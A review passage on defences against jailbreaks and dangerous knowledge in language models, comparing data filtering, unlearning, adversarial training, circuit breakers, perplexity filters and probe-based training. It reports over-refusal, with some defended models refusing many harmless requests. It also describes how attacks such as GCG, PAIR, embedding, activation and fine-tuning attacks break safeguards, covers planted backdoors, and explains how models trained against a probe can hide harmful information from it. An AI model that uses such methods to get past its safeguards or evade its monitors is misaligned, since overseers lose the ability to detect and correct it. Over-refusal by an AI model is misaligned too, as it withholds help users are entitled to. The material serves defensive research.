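WMDP-Bio is especially easy to game. According to O'Brien and colleagues, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. An attack that raises an unlearned model from 26% to 46% could therefore have restored only its test-taking skill. The 66% for rerouting is well above that, so it probably includes recovered knowledge. How much is uncertain, because a model that combines a little knowledge with good guessing can score higher than either alone would allow.

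### Models that never learned

Filtering removes the unwanted text before pretraining, so there is nothing to unlearn. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their full filter first keeps every document that contains fewer than two technical terms from a list. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents, about 8% of the total, to remove. The full filter used less than 1% as much computation as training. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the listed terms.

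The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, barely more than it would by always choosing the longest option, so O'Brien and colleagues needed harder tests. They dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model is never shown the options together. The researchers instead give it the question and compare the probability it assigns to each answer. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did no visible harm to their general knowledge.

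The attackers then fine-tuned the models on the forget set, which consists of 24,453 documents on the subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training. The single update that undid most unlearning on Llama 3 used 64 texts of at most 512 tokens each, or under 33,000 tokens. The models differ, so the ratio of roughly 9,000 between these token counts isn't exact, but it is so large that an unlearned model that recovers this quickly can hardly be learning the subject from scratch.

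O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the filtered models' activations, optimising disturbances at several layers on 32 questions and testing them on others. The attacks raised the models' multiple-choice scores, although the models had never learned the material. They failed when the answer options didn't appear together. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbances gave the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Embedding and activation attacks on unlearned models might owe some of their success to the same effect. Running those attacks on a filtered model as a control would reveal it.

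### Tests of filtering in 2026

Later studies confirm that the effects of filtering training data last longer than those of unlearning, but their results differ on how long. These studies use smaller models and substitute medical knowledge, which is harmless, for dangerous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed either whole documents or only individual medical tokens. With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute, and with token filtering, only as well as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. The effect grew with model size, and the token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams. Filtering was also ten times as robust to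 fine-tuning as the unlearning method RMU.

In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported a less comforting result in *DETER*. They counted how many tokens of medical papers from the database PubMed a filtered model had to train on before its loss on such papers fell to that of an unfiltered model. They also tested a method that follows every 50 ordinary pretraining updates with one step of gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters.

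| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

Document filtering alone became no more durable as models grew. Undoing it took 0.13 million tokens of further training in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, and 0.10 million in the largest, which had a billion. Gradient ascent during pretraining took 3 times as many tokens to undo in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest. But the 2.09 million tokens needed in the largest model were only about 0.01% of the amount used to pretrain it.

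Different measures probably explain much of why 100,000 tokens can undo filtering here when 300 million did not in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning the facts that an exam would test. The unfiltered model in the comparison had not been fine-tuned on PubMed, so the filtered model could catch up partly by adapting to the papers' format. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fine-tuning settings that worked fastest against each model. Their figures are a good warning that a model can adapt to a subject quickly, but they don't reliably estimate how quickly it would learn to answer hard questions about it.

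Neither study shows how filtering would work in a frontier model. A larger model trained on more text has more chances to learn from whatever the filter missed, and might also work out facts the filter removed from related ones. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method that tolerates labeling mistakes. The developer keeps the unwanted text in the training data but lets it update only a reserved part of the network, which can later be removed. Unwanted documents that the labels missed also updated mainly the reserved part. When researchers used this method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology.

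### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did not, because that method disrupts how they process the subject wherever the text comes from. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore gave better protection than either alone, but no combination of defences withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

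This weakness can be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else. Anyone who can find the documents can supply them to an open-weight model, though they may not gain much from the model if they already have the documents.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Removing toxic text from the training data doesn't reliably produce a model that resists attempts to make it toxic, and sometimes makes the model easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without having learned anything in particular. Filtering weapons research out of the data may therefore leave a model that is willing to help with a weapon but doesn't know how.

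A determined attacker can also keep training the model. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run those can run attacks several times longer. Good training data may be harder to get. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. Some of the relevant biological data is already public, however. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers have since fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of the abilities that the filter was meant to limit.

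## Training models to withstand continuous attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to behave well on inputs that an attack has just found. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is practical for image classifiers because finding each attack takes only one to five gradient computations. Finding a GCG suffix takes thousands of runs of a language model, and the suffixes go out of date as training changes the model.

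In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues trained models against altered embeddings. Finding one attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains against GCG suffixes. R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation for a whole training run.

Every text prompt determines a set of embeddings, so a model that behaved well for every possible embedding would withstand every text attack. No training gets close to that, and defenders instead train models against small changes to the embeddings or activations, then test whether the protection extends to text.

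### The inner search and the outer update

The training has two levels:

min_θ Σ_*i* max_{‖δ_*i*‖ ≤ ε} L(*x*_*i* + δ_*i*, *y*_*i*; θ)

The inner search keeps the weights θ fixed and looks for the perturbation δ_*i* that most raises the loss on the desired reply *y*_*i*. The outer update then changes the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation. The two steps alternate, so the attack adapts to the model throughout training.

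The bound ε limits how far the perturbation can move a vector. Suppose a harmful request lies at 0 on a line and a harmless one at 2. With a bound of 0.5, the model has to learn to refuse everything from −0.5 to 0.5. With a bound of 3, it has to refuse everything from −3 to 3, including the harmless request. A bound that is too large therefore teaches the model to refuse harmless requests, while one that is too small gives little protection.

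Xhonneux and colleagues let each token's vector move by at most a tenth of the average embedding's length. A region that small probably contains no other token's vector, and it certainly doesn't contain a 20-token suffix. The argument that continuous attacks include all text attacks therefore doesn't apply to their training, and experiments are needed to find out whether that training protects against text attacks.

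### Continuous adversarial training

The inner search in Xhonneux and colleagues' method, CAT, uses the signed-gradient update from embedding-space attacks. It looks for a perturbation that makes a specific harmful reply *ŷ* likely. The outer update then minimises

L = −log *p*(*y* | *x* + δ) + log *p*(*ŷ* | *x* + δ)

where *y* is a refusal. The second term can fall forever as the harmful reply becomes less likely, so the method nearly stops rewarding improvement past a cut-off. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

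A variant called CAPO compares the model with its original version, so it doesn't need the extra conversations. It measures how much the log probability of the refusal has risen relative to that of the harmful reply, and pushes this difference towards a fixed target. Going past the target raises the loss again, which reduces the incentive to refuse everything.

The table shows results on 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones, so each request is worth 2.5 points. PAIR uses another model to rewrite the request.

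| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.1 |
| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.4 |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.7 |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.8 |
| | CAPO | 20% | 7.5% | 64% | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5% | 10% | 97.5% | 6.3 |
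| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 95% | 6.0 |

Training on perturbed vectors with CAT or CAPO greatly reduced GCG's success on all three models, although neither method used adversarial suffixes in training. The results against PAIR are less consistent. On Mistral, CAT barely helped. CAPO helped a lot but made the model refuse about a third of the harmless requests, so some of its robustness there may be a greater tendency to refuse.

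The perturbations seem to matter, because Gemma became no more robust when Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without them. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses of embedding attacks and GCG across versions of Gemma, but the reported *p*-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models.

Common benchmarks can miss excessive refusals. Researchers usually run tests such as MMLU without chat formatting tokens, and a model that refuses too much in a chat may answer normally without them. R2D2 did well on such tests but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, as its training examples were. It would refuse "Tell me a story" but agree to a politer version, and a polite tone could also get it to answer harmful requests.

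Later work tries to explain and refine the method. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for simplified linear transformers, that an upper bound on the harm from text attacks falls as the perturbations allowed in training get larger. On Gemma, larger perturbations improved robustness but lowered MMLU scores. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the embedding attacks but gives more weight to the examples the model handles worst.

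### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation δ to the activations instead of the embeddings. If *f* is the part of the model before the chosen layer and *g* the part after it, the loss becomes L(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*). *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) argues that later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so an attack there might trigger a failure that is hard to find through inputs. The paper acknowledges that some of the perturbed activations match no real input. Its aim is to protect against unfamiliar inputs, not against someone who edits activations.

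Casper and colleagues' inner search only made the desired reply less likely, without aiming for any particular bad one. On images, training this way improved robustness to new attacks much more than training on perturbed inputs did. On text classification, the advantage over training on perturbed embeddings was only about 1%. The results for text generation were mixed, and some settings strengthened backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted and that a trigger activates. They did not test jailbreaks.

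*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) targets a specific harmful reply in the inner search, which looks for changes at four layers that make the model produce that reply. The outer update then trains the model to refuse despite those changes. The search changes only the prompt's activations because the harmful reply and the refusal contain different tokens.

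The table compares ordinary refusal training with a version that adds both embedding and latent attacks.

| Test on Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Opening of a harmful reply written in | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
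| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Extra refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. Adding the continuous attacks helped more against PAIR, which refusal training alone had made slightly more successful. The last column combines two kinds of attack, so it doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing activations. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding attacks alone. Adding latent attacks to these raised compliance with harmless requests from 94.4% to 96.2%, close to the original model's 97.6%.

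The backdoor experiments are better evidence that this training can affect inputs nobody has found. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five models in which other researchers had hidden a trigger for harmful replies. Preference training without the trigger mostly failed to remove the behaviour. Adding latent attacks worked much better on all five models, with little effect on ordinary replies. The team knew roughly what the harmful replies looked like, so they could aim the latent attacks at producing them.

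The protection has limits even against text prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues could still get harmful information from their Llama 3 model by asking for it in an ordinary question about history. Mishra and colleagues also found that activation steering stopped most refusals in a Llama 3 8B model that had undergone latent adversarial training.

Adversarial training can cause fewer unnecessary refusals than heavy refusal training, but still more than the original model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that Llama 2 refused 51.0% of the prompts in an over-refusal test after refusal training, but only 17.5% after CAT. For Llama 3, the figures were 39.5% after refusal training and 28.5% after latent adversarial training. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) trains against the removal of refusal features, then adds a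 calibration step to reduce refusals of harmless requests.

### Circuit breaking

CAT and latent adversarial training teach a model to keep refusing under attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breaking, which tries to make the internal states that produce a harmful answer unusable, so that the answer becomes incoherent even if the model never starts to refuse.

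Its main version is representation rerouting, the method that other researchers later used for unlearning. The loss is

L = *c*_s · max(0, cos(*h*_old, *h*_new)) + *c*_r · ‖*r*_old − *r*_new‖

The first term makes the new activations on harmful text, *h*_new, perpendicular to the originals, as in unlearning. The maximum stops training from pushing them in the opposite direction. The second term keeps the activations *r* on ordinary text close to their original values. During training, the weight *c*_s falls and *c*_r rises.

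A safety-trained model normally refuses harmful requests, so it rarely enters the states that the defender wants to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some training examples, leaving only the harmful replies. The method needs examples of harmful replies but not of attacks. In one test, they wrote the start of a harmful reply for the model, and its activations began to diverge from the original model's before it had generated any tokens.

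The first results were impressive. The table shows attack success rates before and after rerouting.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B, before | After | Mistral 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Opening of a harmful reply written in | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Refusal signal altered in the activations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
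| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |

Conversation scores fell by less than 1%. On a sample of ordinary conversations, unnecessary refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. The protection was strongest for the kinds of harm in the training data, and training on cybercrime alone generalised less well than training on broad categories. All these tests used single-turn conversations.

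Within two months, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for embedding attacks on both models. The original rates of 9.6% and 15.7% reflected the limits of the attack used as well as the strength of the defence.

This doesn't show that users of a hosted model could do the same with text, and Zou and colleagues had called the embedding attack unrealistically strong. But they had also presented their results under such attacks as evidence of worst-case robustness, and the re-evaluation refutes that claim. The low success rates for GCG and PAIR may still accurately describe how the defence performs against those attacks.

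### Filters and fixed attacks

A developer can also inspect the prompt before the model answers it. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than any request in AdvBench. It caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts on each of five models. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary prompts, and a version that checked short stretches of text rejected about 9%.

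They then tested an attacker who knew about the filter by adding perplexity to GCG's loss. This made the attack much less effective, so they concluded that the filter worked even against an informed attacker using the optimisers available in 2023. A perplexity filter would probably let through many of the fluent prompts that Thompson and Sklar's search produced the next year.

Both the filter and circuit breaking seemed stronger when researchers tested them with attacks that weren't well suited to the defence. An evaluation is adaptive if the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack accordingly. A fixed attack can fail because the model is no longer vulnerable, or because the defence has disrupted that particular search while other attacks could still work. Developers can also overfit to a fixed set of attacks. Zou and colleagues, for example, chose their training settings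 using attack prompts that weren't adapted to the defence.

Jain and colleagues note that attackers in computer vision eventually broke the proposed detectors for adversarial images, even when the detectors' weights were secret. Schwinn and Geisler describe adversarial training as one of the few defences that have held up under later testing. It has an advantage because it already attacks the current model during training, but each search for an attack is short and covers only perturbations within a set bound.

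Defences are still commonly tested against fixed sets of attacks. *AnchorRep* (2026) changes a model's internal representations to stop suffixes from transferring to it. None of the 25 suffixes from Mistral or the 25 from Qwen worked on the defended Llama 3. With only 25 suffixes from each model, a true success rate of around 10% could still produce no successes. The suffixes also came from searches on other models, so the test gives little evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker who can optimise against the defended model. Unnecessary refusals fell from 18.0% to 10.0% for Mistral but rose from 23.6% to 36.4% for Vicuna. The attention damping that Ben-Tov and colleagues proposed also still needs an adaptive test.

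### Training against probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. Zou and colleagues used probes to stop a reply as soon as any token looked harmful. On Llama 3, this lowered the average attack success rate across five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting, though the attacks weren't designed to fool the probe.

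*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the probe's score to train the model. The loss for a token with score *z* is max(0, 1 + *z*), where positive scores mean "harmful". A score of 2 gives a loss of 3, a score of −0.5 gives a loss of 0.5, and a score of −1 or less gives a loss of 0. A second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

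Training against a fixed probe reduced the loss to zero, but the harmfulness of the replies stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if a probe reads only the first of two numbers in an activation, training can make that number negative while the second comes to carry the same information. The probe then detects no harm, although the model behaves as before.

Updating the probe after every change to the model largely fixed this, because the probe could still detect the information after it moved. Harmful compliance fell substantially in a Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed and in a Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse. The models also resisted GCG and written-in openings better, although on Llama, ordinary preference training protected better against GCG.

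After training, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the models' replies to harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as slang for delicious. Many other replies were incoherent, especially Mistral's. The scoring rubric rates incoherent text as low in harmfulness, so a low score can mean that the model has become worse at answering rather than better at judging requests.

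This may also explain why removing refusal directions barely affected these models, since a model that seldom refuses has little refusal to remove. The edit changed their harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, while standard Llama 3's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. An attacker could instead look for whatever in the model turns a harmful request into a harmful answer, and the paper says that its attacks were not adaptive.

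The method worked more cleanly for honesty in Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model. Its honesty score on prompts that pressured it to lie rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, and its replies stayed coherent. After training, new probes detected dishonesty and harmfulness almost as well as before. This is encouraging because critics worry that this approach will teach models to evade the tools used to monitor them.

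There is little evidence on larger and more recent models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Sheshadri and colleagues used only models with fewer than 10 billion. The experiment on Qwen3 tested honesty, not resistance to harmful requests. A reasoning model writes a long passage before it answers. The extra steps give the model more chances to detect an attack, but the attack can also influence more of them. Results from small chat models don't show which effect would be larger.

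### Does the knowledge change?

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that latent attacks would help training remove the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour instead of covering them up. They tested this on Zephyr 7B by adding latent attacks to two unlearning methods, then retraining the models on two examples from the forgotten subject, up to 20 times. This retraining closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model's scores when the unlearning had included latent attacks, compared with 74.7% when it had not. They say their results support the hypothesis but do not confirm it.

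Two examples can't have taught the models the answers, so most of the recovered knowledge must have stayed in the weights. The smaller recovery could mean that latent attacks removed some of it or hid it in a way that takes longer to undo. Results from stronger fine-tuning support the second explanation. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, the best tampering attack brought the model unlearned with RMU and latent attacks to a higher score than the model unlearned with RMU alone.

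The same paper tests eight versions of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse harmful requests, including Meta's standard model, one with circuit breakers and one with latent adversarial training. Tampering broke all of them. The scoring didn't check whether the answers were correct, but such a short fine-tuning run can't have taught the models everything in those answers.

The probe experiments don't show that knowledge disappeared either. A model that still represents a request as harmful could have lost the ability to carry it out, or could have kept that ability and learned to respond with something unrelated. Retraining the model on some harmful topics and testing it on unrelated harmful topics, as Deeb and Roger did with separate facts, would help distinguish the two. Until a defence passes a test like that, it is safer to assume that the defence has made the knowledge harder to reach and left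 most of it in place.
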